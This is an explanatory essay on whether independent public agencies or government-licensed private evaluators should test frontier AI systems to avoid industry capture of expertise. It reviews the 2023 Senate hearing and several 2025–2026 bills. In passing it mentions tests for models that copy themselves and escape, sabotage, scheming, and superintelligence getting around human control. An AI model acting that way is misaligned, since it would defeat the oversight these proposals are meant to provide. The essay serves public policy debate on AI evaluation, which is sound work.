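# Independent government AI agencies as a guard against corporate capture of AI expertise

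## What an independent AI agency is and why expertise is the issue

An independent AI agency is a public body with its own technical staff that can judge AI systems without relying on the companies that build them. Proposals for one go back to at least 2014 in the United States, and they differ considerably on what powers it should have. Most start from the premise that governments do not understand the technology well enough to govern it and are not learning fast enough to catch up.

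Suppose a company assures the government that its new model will not help anyone make a biological weapon. To check, officials need an evaluation, a structured test of what an AI system can do, how it behaves and whether its safeguards hold. The company controls access to the model and employs many of the people who know how to run the test. Many of the others depend on the company or one of its rivals for grants, computing power or contracts. The officials can take the company's word, ask someone with a stake in the industry, or go without an answer.

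*The Case for a Federal Robotics Commission* (Calo, 2014) opens with a milder version of this problem, which American road-safety officials faced when Toyota drivers alleged that their cars had accelerated without warning. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration found a mechanical fault (floor mats could trap the accelerator pedal), but other experts suspected the software, and Congress ordered a search for electronic causes. The agency lacked the expertise to carry one out, so it asked NASA, whose engineers reported in February 2011 that they had found no electronic cause. This worked because the government already had another body that understood complex software and had no commercial interest in cars. Calo argues that a regulatory system cannot depend on borrowing engineers from NASA. The closest equivalents to NASA for AI are two public testing bodies, the UK AI Security Institute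 (UK AISI) and its American counterpart, CAISI, and much of the current debate is about whether bodies like these can fill that role.

### Capture, with and without a regulator

Regulatory capture occurs when a public body's decisions are steered away from the public interest and towards the interests of the industry it oversees. It can happen in several ways, and a remedy for one may not work against another.

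The oldest account of regulatory capture explains it by material interest. The economist George Stigler concluded in 1971 that "regulation is acquired by the industry and designed and operated primarily for its benefit", which Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, treats as the seminal statement of the theory. A badly designed rule may cost each member of the public very little and earn a handful of firms a great deal, so only the firms organise. The revolving door, the movement of staff between a public body and the companies it oversees, can also give officials a career interest in favouring those companies.

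An agency with incorruptible staff can still lose control of its decisions if the industry supplies the facts. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner called this "information capture" in 2010. She worried in particular that firms can give a regulator more technical material than it can review. Calo gives an example of an agency that depended on outsiders for facts, though not of one overwhelmed with material. By 2014 the Federal Communications Commission had spent ten years considering "cognitive radios", which pick their own frequency and power. Engineers at universities and at Microsoft thought the safety problems could be solved. Calo asks what the commission was to do when established providers or the Navy told it that the risk of interference was still too high. The objectors may well have been right, but the commission was badly placed to find out.

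An industry can also capture regulators through their outlook. James Kwak, writing about financial regulation, used the phrase "cultural capture" for regulators who adopt an industry's view because they identify with its people, respect their standing or move in the same circles. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) relays a possible case from the legal scholar Waldman: in more than fifteen hearings of one Senate committee between 2015 and 2020, technology executives presented privacy as a matter of each user's control over their data, and the Federal Trade Commission's guidance frequently deferred to industry practice. This evidence is suggestive at best, because a regulator who agrees with an industry looks much the same whether the industry has captured her or persuaded her. That makes cultural capture the hardest kind to prove. It is also the hardest to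 prevent through hiring, since the experts an agency most needs will often have learned their trade inside the companies.

Unlike the capture described above, capture of expertise does not require a regulator. It occurs when the people who understand a technology depend on its makers for pay, funding, data or access, so that government has no disinterested experts to ask. This can happen before anyone has drafted a statute, and it can shape the statute. Leach studied the six "Oversight of AI" hearings that a Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony, and describes the participants as overwhelmingly representatives of the technology industry. She also points to the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, chaired by a former chief executive of Google, which recommended in March 2020 that the government pay for a national AI research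 infrastructure.

Testifying does not guarantee influence over the outcome, and Leach writes as a committed critic of the companies. But her paper also contains a warning for supporters of a new agency. It cites Schneider's argument that believing only those who fully understand a technology can regulate it invites undue industry influence. If that is right, "government lacks expertise" is a risky slogan, because it can justify deferring to the people who already have expertise as easily as it can justify building public expertise.

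### What such an agency would do, and whom it would be independent of

An AI agency could do any of four jobs. It might advise legislators, courts and other regulators by answering their questions. It might evaluate models by running its own tests. It might go further and set standards, deciding which test results are acceptable. And it might license models, with the power to forbid a release or withdraw permission later.

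One agency need not do all of these jobs. NASA evaluated Toyota's software and left the decision to the road-safety agency. UK AISI evaluates models from frontier developers (the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models) but has no regulatory powers. A small staff can advise, but evaluation requires people who can work hands-on with a model, as well as access to it. For pre-deployment testing (evaluation before public release), that means the developer's consent or a law that compels access. A licensing body needs all of this, and companies have the most reason to try to capture it because they badly want the approval it can grant. They have less to gain from capturing an advisory body, though industry can still shape its advice, and others can ignore that advice.

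"Independent" is just as ambiguous. It can mean independent of industry, so that the agency has its own money, experts and means of testing. It can also mean independent of elected politicians. American statutes have tried to secure this with for-cause removal protection, which allows an agency's head to be dismissed only for stated reasons such as neglect of duty. An agency can have one kind of independence without the other. A commission with this protection may still be funded by user fees, which are payments from the companies it regulates, and hire its technical staff from those companies. A testing team inside a ministry may take nothing from industry but lose its budget after the next election. The biological weapon case supports the first kind of independence, but proposals often go on to call for the second without a separate argument.

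### The proposals of 2014 to 2021

Calo proposed the Federal Robotics Commission as an advisory body that would accumulate knowledge. He complained that each part of government dealt with robots separately and learned little from the others. Nevada's 2011 law on driverless cars defined an autonomous vehicle as one in which artificial intelligence substitutes for a human operator in any respect. That definition included cars already on sale with automatic crash-avoidance braking and would have placed heavy obligations on them, so the state had to repeal the law and start again. Ignorance could also make agencies too lenient. Some critics thought that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved robotic surgery too quickly by treating it as a variant of keyhole surgery.

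Calo wanted a handful of engineers working next to specialists in law and policy. They would advise other agencies and lawmakers, file briefs in court cases involving complicated software, and direct research money. They would write no rules, at least at first, because he thought general enforcement "highly undesirable" so early in the technology's life. He conceded that existing bodies such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology could in theory hold the same knowledge, but argued that scattering it would make less sense as robotics grew, and that the country would then want the beginnings of an agency that could one day regulate in earnest. Reason's *Do We Really Need a Federal Robotics Commission?* cited bureaucratic precedent to doubt that the body would remain merely advisory, despite his good intentions. Calo's own description of how it might grow supported that doubt.

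Andrew Tutt's "An FDA for Algorithms" (2017) proposed a federal agency with the power to decide whether certain complex and dangerous algorithms could be sold, much as the FDA does with drugs. The advocacy group Public Knowledge returned to the advisory model in 2018. According to Axios' *How an AI agency could help government wrangle autonomous machines*, the group wanted a body that would support existing regulators on shared problems, attract AI practitioners into government, find gaps in the law, and keep public agencies from getting locked in to AI vendors. The last aim reflects the government's position as both a customer of these companies and their overseer.

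Two proposals from 2021 focused on governments' dependence on companies. Fleischmann and Greenberg (2021), in *A Fair Artificial Intelligence Research & Regulation (FAIRR) Bureau*, warned that developers were already making policy through their choices about data and design, and asked the Biden administration for an independent agency to do research and recommend policy. They wanted to draw its experts from the private sector as well as from government, universities and non-profit groups, so their idea of independence did not exclude people who had worked in industry. Whittlestone and Clark (2021), in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, focused more on governments' capacity to monitor AI than on which institution should do it. They argued that governments lacked detailed information about AI and should invest in systematically measuring what the systems can do and what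 effects they have. Their proposal covers evaluation and leaves advice and regulation to whoever needs the results. VentureBeat's *AI Weekly* quoted their view that governments should play the central role and subcontract other parts to third parties, an early sign that public and private testing might mix.

Jack Clark, one of the paper's two authors, worked for the frontier developer Anthropic. His involvement shows how hard it already was to write knowledgeably about public expertise in AI without someone from a company, though it does not count against the paper's argument.

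### The Senate hearing of May 2023

The idea reached a wide audience on 16 May 2023, when a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee heard Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI; Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University who had also founded AI companies; and Christina Montgomery of IBM. People often remember the hearing because Altman and Marcus both backed a new agency. *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023), the full exchange published the same day, shows that their requests were rather different.

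Asked for specific reforms, Altman listed three. An agency would license any AI effort above a certain level of capability and could take the licence away. Safety standards would include tests a model must pass before deployment, such as whether it can copy itself and escape. Experts from outside both the company and the agency would carry out independent audits. He said it would be easiest to set the licensing threshold by the amount of computing used, but he would prefer to base it on capabilities, such as the ability to help create novel biological agents. He wanted the scheme because of the power of the systems to come, and did not think the models of the day needed it.

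Marcus's list began with a safety review like the FDA's before any wide release, in which the developer would have to show scientifically qualified outsiders that the benefits outweighed the harms. He also wanted a "nimble monitoring agency" that would keep watching products after release and could recall them, and money for safety research. His reasons were mainly about knowledge. When Senator Durbin asked which existing agency could cope, Marcus answered, according to the official record (*Senate Hearing 118-037*), that many could respond in part, but that the number of risks, the volume of information to follow and the need for technical expertise and coordination called for a Cabinet-level organisation. He also said that the big companies' preferred plan came down to "trust us", and asked for independent scientists to have access to models before release.

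Marcus proposed a Cabinet department, which would answer to the president, so he was asking only for independence from industry. Senator Welch left the hearing convinced that Congress needed an agency. No one there pointed out that he had a different kind in mind, an independent commission like those Congress once created for the railroads and Wall Street.

Several senators recognized that expertise would be a problem. Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the session, told the witnesses that Congress could create ten new agencies, but without resources, and above all scientific expertise, "you guys will run circles around 'em". Senator Kennedy asked Altman whether he would be qualified to administer the rules he had just proposed. Altman said that he loved his current job. When Kennedy asked whether other people were qualified, Altman said OpenAI would be happy to send recommendations. Kennedy's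 question was reasonable, but the exchange illustrates captured expertise, because a senator looking for someone to oversee frontier developers turned to a frontier developer for names.

Participants in the hearing also raised doubts about a new agency. Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, said that agencies "usually get captured by the interests that they're supposed to regulate", and proposed letting people who had been harmed sue the companies instead. Marcus himself called capture an obvious danger, which could produce rules that look like action but mainly shut out small firms. Montgomery wanted to regulate particular uses of AI through existing authorities. But she agreed with Senator Coons that those authorities were short of resources and powers, and later conceded that she could imagine a need for a specialised agency too.

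### Where the positions part

Three positions have grown out of these exchanges. The first is that a publicly funded agency should employ its own experts and test models itself. The second is that government needs outside judgement but should get it by approving private organisations to audit AI developers, and should supervise those organisations without matching their skills. They are called licensed verifiers here and independent verification organizations in US bills. Altman's call for independent audits already points in this direction. The third is that there should be no new agency. Dickinson, a recent advocate, argues that general law on fraud, injury and contract can deal with AI as it dealt with earlier technologies, that lawmakers cannot gather the knowledge that detailed rules require, and that the largest companies would end up shaping any new regime Congress built.

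All three camps worry about capture, Dickinson as much as anyone, but they disagree about the facts, starting with how much of the expertise the companies hold and whether their money biases the judgement of the people they pay. If it mostly does not, private auditors look much safer. The camps also disagree about whether a government can hire people who could earn far more elsewhere and get them access to the models. If it cannot, a public agency will exist in little more than name. The other disputed questions are whether politicians would leave such an agency alone once its findings became inconvenient, and whether older regulators in nuclear power, medicines and aviation have kept their own judgement while depending on industry for so much of what they know.

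## The case for a publicly funded agency that tests AI systems

People who want a public testing agency seldom set out their whole case in one place. Their bills, testimony and policy papers together yield an argument with five premises:

1. Overseeing powerful AI systems takes expert judgement about what those systems can do.
2. Most people with that judgement depend on AI companies for pay, funding, data or access.
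3. Such dependence can bias what experts study, what they say and what they publish.
4. Neither the market nor the universities will supply enough experts who are free of it.
5. A public body with its own staff, its own computing power and a right of access to the models can supply them.

If these premises are all true, a government that intends to oversee AI has good reason to fund such a body. Few people dispute that oversight needs expert judgement. The other premises are empirical, and two of them look safer than they are because they are worded with "can". Money can bias experts, but the argument holds only if it does so often enough to change what governments learn. A public body can in principle employ disinterested experts, but it may be unable to fill its posts.

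A public agency depends on the politicians who fund it. The argument for one therefore also requires that this dependence distort its findings less than company money would, a comparison its supporters tend to leave out.

### How dependence might distort what governments hear

Politicians usually argue first that companies have a conflict of interest when they test their own products. "No industry gets to police itself, and AI shouldn't be the exception," said Representative Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, in her office's release *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Marcus made much the same complaint in 2023.

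In September 2026, after swarms of AI agents had hacked into public websites and systems, Senators Hawley and Blumenthal told congressional leaders in a letter that "Industry-led evaluations are not enough" (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Hawley had doubted the value of a new agency at the 2023 hearing, but he and Blumenthal now wanted a vote on compulsory federal testing under the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025).

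The case for a public agency rests on the claim that outside experts are compromised too, so governments cannot solve the problem of companies testing their own systems just by asking outsiders. Shearer and Davies (2026) make this claim from the British left in *Code Dependency*. They argue that today's most advanced models cannot exist without the infrastructure of a few very large firms, which also set the research agenda by providing venture funding to start-ups and sponsoring academic partnerships and conferences. They cite Meredith Whittaker, a former Google employee, who concluded in her 2021 essay "The Steep Cost of Capture" that these advantages give the firms significant control over the future of the technology.

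A university group may need a company to provide a model, computing time and permission to look inside the system. The group can report every result honestly and still pick, year after year, questions that the company is content to see answered. However, Shearer and Davies infer this kind of influence from the structure of the industry and do not measure whether sponsored researchers reach different conclusions from unsponsored ones.

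Private evaluators raise a more familiar version of this worry. In October 2026 Anthropic representatives were showing lawmakers a draft bill under which evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically assess each developer and its models. Developers could pay these evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the outcome, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, which relays a Politico report. That condition rules out paying for a particular result, but an evaluator would still have a reason to please the developer and win next year's contract, unless someone else does the hiring.

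### Why the market and the universities might not be enough

Some supporters of public testing think private testing could eventually work. In *The path for federal frontier AI governance*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that the government has to test AI systems first because an independent private market in AI assurance does not exist yet and will take time to grow. If a healthy market appeared, the government could gradually hand the work over to private firms while keeping the right to approve them. On this view, the shortage of disinterested experts is temporary, and the public agency might shrink later.

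In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology gives a reason to doubt that a private market for AI assessments will develop. It was commenting on a framework that would require CAISI to test models before release but leave other assessments to a private industry built from scratch. The institute suggests that, with only about five frontier developers, government assessment could be faster and more independent. An auditor with five possible clients would find it harder to lose one than an auditor of ordinary companies would.

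Universities, by contrast, are nominally independent but have too little computing power, so Shearer and Davies want public computing and data to go first to independent researchers, public bodies, non-profit groups and smaller organisations. They also want action against the loss of people and ideas to big companies. Without it, the state could end up training future employees for the industry.

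Sitaraman and Eyre, writing in 2023 at the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a law-school policy group, argue that the federal government has people with AI expertise but far too few of them, spread across offices that coordinate poorly. They name several federal offices that already employed technologists with extensive knowledge of machine learning. Many people assume the government lacks such expertise. Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive who chaired the national commission on AI, said on television, "There's no one in the government that can get it right." Sitaraman and Eyre reply that such statements border on hyperbole.

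Sitaraman and Eyre's examples stop short of testing frontier models. The best known of the offices they describe, the US Digital Service, had 215 employees in January 2022 and spent much of its time repairing government websites. They say AI appears to be a small part of its expertise. Its work on Medicare's payment system shows that good engineers will work for the government, but it is less clear whether the government can attract people who know how to test an unreleased model for dangerous abilities.

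### What an independent test is worth

A simple calculation with hypothetical numbers shows why it matters so much who those people are.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 new models, 100 are dangerous, so a model picked at random has a 10% chance of being dangerous. The developers declare 95 of the 100 dangerous models safe, because they missed the danger or had reason to play it down. They also declare 891 of the 900 harmless models (99%) safe. Of the 986 models declared safe, 95 are dangerous, so when an official hears that a model is safe, the chance that it is dangerous falls only from 10% to about 9.6%. The official has learned almost nothing, because the developer would very probably have said "safe" whether or not the model was dangerous.

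Suppose an independent agency runs a test that catches 80% of dangerous models and gives a false alarm on 5% of harmless ones. It flags 125 models, of which 80 are dangerous, so a warning raises the chance of danger to 64%. It passes the other 875, of which 20 are dangerous, so a pass lowers the chance to 2.3%. The table adds two other testers. One is just as independent but catches only 20% of dangerous models and gives false alarms on 15% of harmless ones. The other is as skilled as the first agency but drops half of its warnings at random to please the developer.

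| Who judges the model | Dangerous models passed, out of 100 | Chance of danger after a pass | Chance of danger after a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | 95 | 9.6% | 36% |
| Independent and skilled | 20 | 2.3% | 64% |
| Independent and unskilled | 80 | 9.5% | 13% |
| Skilled, drops half its warnings | 60 | 6.4% | 64% |

All four rows start from 10%. An official who had already heard the developer say "safe" would start from 9.6%, which makes little difference. The skilled agency's results would then move the official's estimate to 63% or 2.2%, and the unskilled agency's would move it to 12% or 9.1%.

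An independent agency is of little use here if it lacks skill. When the unskilled agency passes a model, the official can be only about as confident in it as they were on the developer's word alone. The unskilled agency also wrongly flags 135 harmless models, compared with 45 for the skilled one, and companies could fairly complain about that.

The last row is awkward for supporters of a public agency. A skilled tester that suppresses half of its warnings is still more useful than an honest but unskilled one. The skilled tester would have to suppress more than nine warnings in ten before its passes were as uninformative as the unskilled agency's. This comparison somewhat overstates the dependent tester's value, because it assumes that officials know how much the tester suppresses and that it suppresses at random. A tester that wants to keep a client is more likely to suppress the warnings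 that would harm the client most. Even so, anyone who prefers a public agency to paid private experts has to show that the agency will be good at testing.

The arithmetic also holds only if the agency's mistakes are independent of the developer's. If the agency borrows the developer's tests, it will tend to miss the same dangerous models, and its pass will add less assurance than the table suggests. This is a reason to give a public tester its own computing power and tools, and enough access to run tests that the developer did not.

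### Experts in what?

Supporters agree that the government needs its own experts, but they disagree about which harms those experts should look for.

The Hawley-Blumenthal bill focuses mostly on systems that could escape human control. Its testing programme would have to help Congress judge whether AI might reach "artificial superintelligence", roughly meaning a system that matches or exceeds people at most mental tasks, works alone for long periods and could modify itself to get around human control. The programme would also have to propose ways of preventing or managing superintelligence, including nationalisation. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which regards superintelligence as a potential catastrophe, praises the bill's frankness in *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*.

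The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, thinks this emphasis misses most of the damage. It complains that the best-known accounts of AI risk concern "technically framed bias or existential risks" and are often cut off from people's material lives. It calls the whole matter a fight about power, not progress, and would rather organise around the effects of data centres on their neighbours, the use of algorithms to set prices and wages, and the gutting of public agencies in the name of efficiency.

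Sitaraman and Eyre are also concerned with more everyday harms. They want technical experts to help regulators who already enforce the law on lending, home appraisals, consumer products and employment. These regulators need to know, for example, whether a lender's algorithm could avoid a particular bias. The experts would also help agencies decide whether to use AI at all. In a 2020 study they cite, 64 of 142 federal agencies had experimented with algorithms.

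An agency with a limited budget could in theory study any harm from AI, but its choice of staff largely determines which ones it does study. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill lists "a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets" among the incidents its programme should test for, alongside sabotage and scheming by AI systems. Finding out whether a model can help to make a weapon takes biologists and security specialists, but a laboratory test of a model reveals little about wages. To find out whether employers are using software to hold down pay, an agency would need economists and the employers' payroll records. A public agency can therefore be biased in what it studies even if it takes no money from companies.

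Shearer and Davies raise a different objection to the focus on frontier models. They call UK AISI one of the most significant clusters of AI expertise outside industry and commend its work on safety in society at large. But they worry that by testing the leading companies' models, it may end up providing "free services (and free PR)" to those companies. The state would pay for work that the developer ought to have done, and the developer could then advertise the result. A fee would cover the cost, but the developer would still get the publicity, and the agency would take on some of the dependence on industry money that it was supposed to avoid.

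### Three designs

The simplest design is an agency that evaluates AI systems but has no regulatory powers, so its staff can concentrate on the technical work. UK AISI and CAISI have been the closest examples.

The agency would maintain its expertise mainly by bringing in new people. The US AI Service that Sitaraman and Eyre propose, which a president could create by executive order, would follow the model of the US Digital Service, which used a special authority to hire technologists outside the usual civil service competition for two years at a time and four at most. This turnover keeps skills current when the technology changes quickly. It also creates a revolving door, since people who must leave within four years will be thinking about their next employer.

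Sitaraman and Eyre would also have Congress create a permanent US Technology Administration to coordinate the government's technical offices and improve recruiting. That might preserve some institutional memory. However, their service would advise agencies that deploy or regulate AI, so its recruiting model would need some changes to suit an agency that evaluates frontier models. No hiring scheme can stop a company or minister from ignoring that agency's reports.

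A licensing regulator does not have that problem, because a company needs its approval. Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat from Washington state, proposed one in October 2026, modelled on the oversight of national banks. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes a new authority that would charter smaller AI companies and manage federal testing, while companies worth $1 billion or more would need a charter from Congress. High-risk systems would have to pass safety tests in isolated government facilities before release. The proposal is a framework, not yet a bill, and does not define "AI company".

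Such a scheme is meant to maintain the regulator's expertise by requiring developers to submit their systems, which lets staff examine the newest ones, and to pay charter fees, which fund staff salaries. Fee revenue can grow with the industry, while appropriations may not. But relying on fees also makes the regulator's budget depend on the companies it approves.

Licensing also does not guarantee that the government will employ many experts. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before release, but *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that it relies on private verification organisations for the testing. Such a regulator could have considerable power but few staff able to check the evidence behind its decisions.

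A licensing body with its own testers can still fail for lack of capacity. In the framework that the Institute for Security and Technology examined, a developer could release its model without a completed mandatory evaluation if CAISI did not finish testing before a deadline. Without the deadline, the developer would lose money every week it waited and would have good reason to press for a quick approval.

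The remaining design is a public laboratory that does its own research. An evaluator or a regulator works on whatever the companies decide to build, but a laboratory could study questions that no company has a commercial reason to study. It is therefore the only one of these designs that directly addresses the worry about who sets the research agenda. Shearer and Davies come close to this design when they suggest using Britain's proposed Sovereign AI body to support alternative lines of research and build capacity outside the big companies.

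If the design works, researchers would stay at such a laboratory because they could choose research problems, publish and train younger colleagues. The obstacle is cost. Shearer and Davies accept that Britain is unlikely to compete at the frontier soon and recommend that it follow a little behind, copying the most valuable innovations cheaply. That may be sensible for public services, but it leaves a gap in safety testing. A laboratory that works with last year's methods can develop good judgement about AI in general without learning what the newest model can do, so it would still need access to the companies' systems.

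### The Hawley-Blumenthal bill

The bill that Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in September 2025 would require the Secretary of Energy to set up an Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program within 90 days of enactment. The program would have strong rights of access to AI systems but no power to license them. Every developer of a system trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations would have to take part and, on request, hand over materials such as the code, the training data and the model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned). A developer that refused could not release the system, even as open source, and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

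The programme would offer classified tests by "red teams", mock attackers as skilled as sophisticated malicious actors. Each participant would receive a formal report on the risks found. However, the bill bars only developers who do not cooperate from releasing their models. A developer that took part and supplied what the Secretary asked for could still sell a model that did badly in every test.

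The sponsors put off deciding what to do about dangerous models. Within 360 days the Secretary would have to send Congress a detailed plan for permanent oversight, which could recommend licensing or a new agency, and then update it every year. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. Learning how to test before deciding what counts as a pass has some merit. But the Secretary could not change the definition of an advanced system without a joint resolution of Congress, which is a slow way to correct a threshold based on computing power.

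Chemical Facility Security News, in *Review* (2025), calls the bill "a de facto regulatory scheme" because it combines demands for information with penalties, and predicts that it would certainly grow into active regulation. The commentary notes that the bill provides no new funding. The bill also has no provisions on hiring or pay. The programme would have a right of access that few testers could expect, but it would have to find first-rate attackers with the Energy Department's existing resources. Without them, it could easily become the unskilled agency in the table.

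The proposal has spread beyond its two sponsors. A much longer draft bill from the office of Senator Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, includes a title on AI risk with the same main section headings as the Hawley-Blumenthal bill.

### The SAFE AI Act

On 19 November 2026 Congresswoman Sara Jacobs released an outline of the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Act with Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, and Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat. According to Jacobs's office, the bill would require safety frameworks, incident reports and greater openness from frontier developers. It would also create civil penalties and a "targeted emergency authority" to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. States could pass stronger laws. Maloy said the bill would bring in "an outside set of eyes", but did not specify whether that meant officials or private auditors.

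The SAFE discussion draft followed about two weeks later and settled that question in favour of officials. According to Hashim and colleagues, it would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies released them or used them internally. Under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, a developer that refused to cooperate would face fines and could not release its model outside the company, but it could still use the model in-house. The SAFE draft would also make models meet government safety standards and let the Commerce Secretary block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. CAISI could require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and to keep people meaningfully in charge of development.

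The draft follows the argument for public expertise more fully than the Hawley-Blumenthal bill does, because the government would do the testing itself and could act on the results. Officials who work inside a company every day would see things that no formal submission contains, but daily contact with its staff could also foster the cultural capture that Kwak described in finance. The draft aims for independence from industry but does little to secure independence from politicians, since a member of the president's Cabinet would have the power to block a release.

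Hashim and colleagues regard delay as the draft's biggest problem. The emergency powers would begin almost at once, but most other measures would not take effect for 18 months. Some delay is hard to avoid if CAISI has to recruit enough evaluators to work inside every frontier developer. Beyer has said he and his co-sponsors are still seeking advice on the text.

Neither bill has become law. In September 2026 Speaker Mike Johnson signalled that the House would not act on AI before the midterm elections, and President Trump dismissed the urgency of federal rules. The elections then gave Democrats majorities in both chambers from January 2027. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that some incoming committee leaders were already lobbying against a special House panel on AI, to protect their committees' control of the subject. Any bill that Congress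 passes will need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each chamber, and Democrats will hold less than two-thirds of the seats in each.

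## The case for private evaluators licensed by government

Supporters of licensed verifiers agree that AI companies should not judge their own products, but they do not want the government to employ the testers. They argue that a private organisation can hire within weeks and pay salaries that a civil service cannot. If several such organisations compete, a developer gains less by winning over one of them than by winning over a single national agency. The government's smaller role is to decide who is fit to test, check their work, and withdraw the licence of anyone who does it badly.

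### Regulatory markets

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, and Jack Clark of Anthropic generalized the idea in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). They propose that the government set the outcome it wants and require companies to buy oversight from a licensed private regulator. The private regulators would choose their own methods and compete for business, and the government would license them according to whether they achieve the outcome. For self-driving cars, the outcome might be a maximum accident rate, which officials would check by counting accidents, without needing to understand the software.

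Judging private verifiers by their clients' safety records is attractive to a government short of experts, but it suits frequent accidents better than rare catastrophes. A government cannot wait for a verifier's client to cause an epidemic before deciding that the verifier was too lenient. It has to judge verifiers by their methods, which requires some of the expertise it had hoped to do without.

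Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes a voluntary scheme. A developer could submit to a private body, authorised and overseen by government, which would certify that the developer met a heightened standard of care. In return, the developer would be protected from lawsuits over harm caused by customers who misused its models. Ball wants several private bodies to try different approaches because he thinks a central regulator would adapt too slowly. He also wants them to oversee whole companies, because developers adjust their models almost weekly and a rule written for one kind of model soon fails to cover the next. For instance, some thresholds based on model size would not have covered the first "reasoning" models, although these were plainly at the frontier.

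Ball lists cost among the things private bodies could compete on. This competition is dangerous because a certificate gives a developer the same legal protection whichever body issues it, so developers have reason to choose the easiest one. Ball includes safeguards against a race to the bottom, but they depend on the government being able to recognise a lenient certifier.

California's SB 813, introduced in 2025, started from a similar bargain. The original bill would have let the state's attorney general designate private bodies whose certification would have helped developers defend themselves against claims for injury or damage. Fathom, a non-profit group where Ball was a fellow, has promoted the model across the country. Fathom (2026) argues that trying to write perfect, permanent rules will fail because the technology is hard to measure and moves faster than law. Its chief executive,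 Andrew Freedman, instead wants a competitive market of verifiers "who are accountable for real-world outcomes".

### What the auditors would look at

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of what private evaluators would do. It defines an audit as a rigorous check of a developer's safety and security claims by a third party with deep access to confidential information. Auditors would also compare the developer's practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice.

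Auditing is broader than testing a model. An auditor might interview staff, read the records of safety decisions, and check how well the company protects its models from theft. A model can do harm while only its developer is using it, so an audit of released products alone would miss part of the risk. Audit findings can also go out of date within days. The paper therefore recommends that auditors state the assumptions behind each conclusion, and that the conclusion lapse when those assumptions stop being true.

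Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" to show how much confidence an audit deserves. The lowest, AAL-1, matches the best of current practice and relies heavily on what the company tells the auditor. AAL-2, which they recommend as a near-term goal for the leading developers, gives auditors more access to confidential information and relies less on the company's statements. At the highest level, AAL-4, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company, but Brundage and colleagues concede that neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 is feasible yet. A government that licenses private auditors today would be relying on audits that cannot catch a developer determined to mislead them. A public agency would face the same technical limits, although it might have legal powers to compel truthful answers.

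To keep auditors independent, the paper calls for disclosure of their financial relationships, standard contracts that stop developers from shopping for a friendly auditor, and cooling-off periods for people who move between auditing and industry in either direction. It also proposes an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002 after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Accounting shows that private auditors can handle sensitive information on a large scale, but Congress still concluded that the profession needed a public overseer.

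Many of the paper's contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI systems or want the market for evaluations to grow, including AVERI, METR, Apollo Research and Fathom. They have practical knowledge that few officials possess, but some of them also have a stake in the demand for audits. The paper's recommendations on disclosure suggest that they would expect readers to notice this stake.

### The FRONTIER Act

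The main attempt to write licensed verifiers into federal law began with the draft Great American AI Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released in June 2026. The director of CAISI would have licensed the verifiers, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). In July the two sponsors introduced a revised version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists it as H.R. 9925, with two more sponsors from each party, and records that it was referred to committee on 23 July.

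The bill covers developers that have trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Each developer's obligations depend on its revenue and its spending on AI over the previous three years.

| Developer | Revenue | Spending on AI | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Any | Any | None required |
| Large frontier | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Yearly audit of compliance with its own safety framework |
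| Very large frontier | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | The same audit, plus continuing assessment by a licensed verifier |

The yearly audit checks whether a company keeps its own promises, while the verifier judges whether those promises and the company's practices are good enough. Under the bill, they are good enough if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of a specified kind. A verifier could measure how much a model helps someone trying to make a weapon. But weighing that help against the model's benefits to medicine or commerce is partly a political judgement, which the bill initially assigns to a private firm.

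A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would issue the licences. Applicants would submit a plan setting out their methods, their staff's qualifications and how they would keep up with the technology. Before granting a licence, the Under Secretary would have to find that the applicant was independent of the AI industry and that every element of its plan was adequate. Panels of outside experts could advise the Under Secretary.

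The Under Secretary would have to revoke the licence if the verifier's methods became obsolete or it lost its independence. The same would apply if models it had verified fell short of the standard, unless the verifier had reported the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. This exception is clever because it makes being candid about problems the best way for a verifier to protect its licence.

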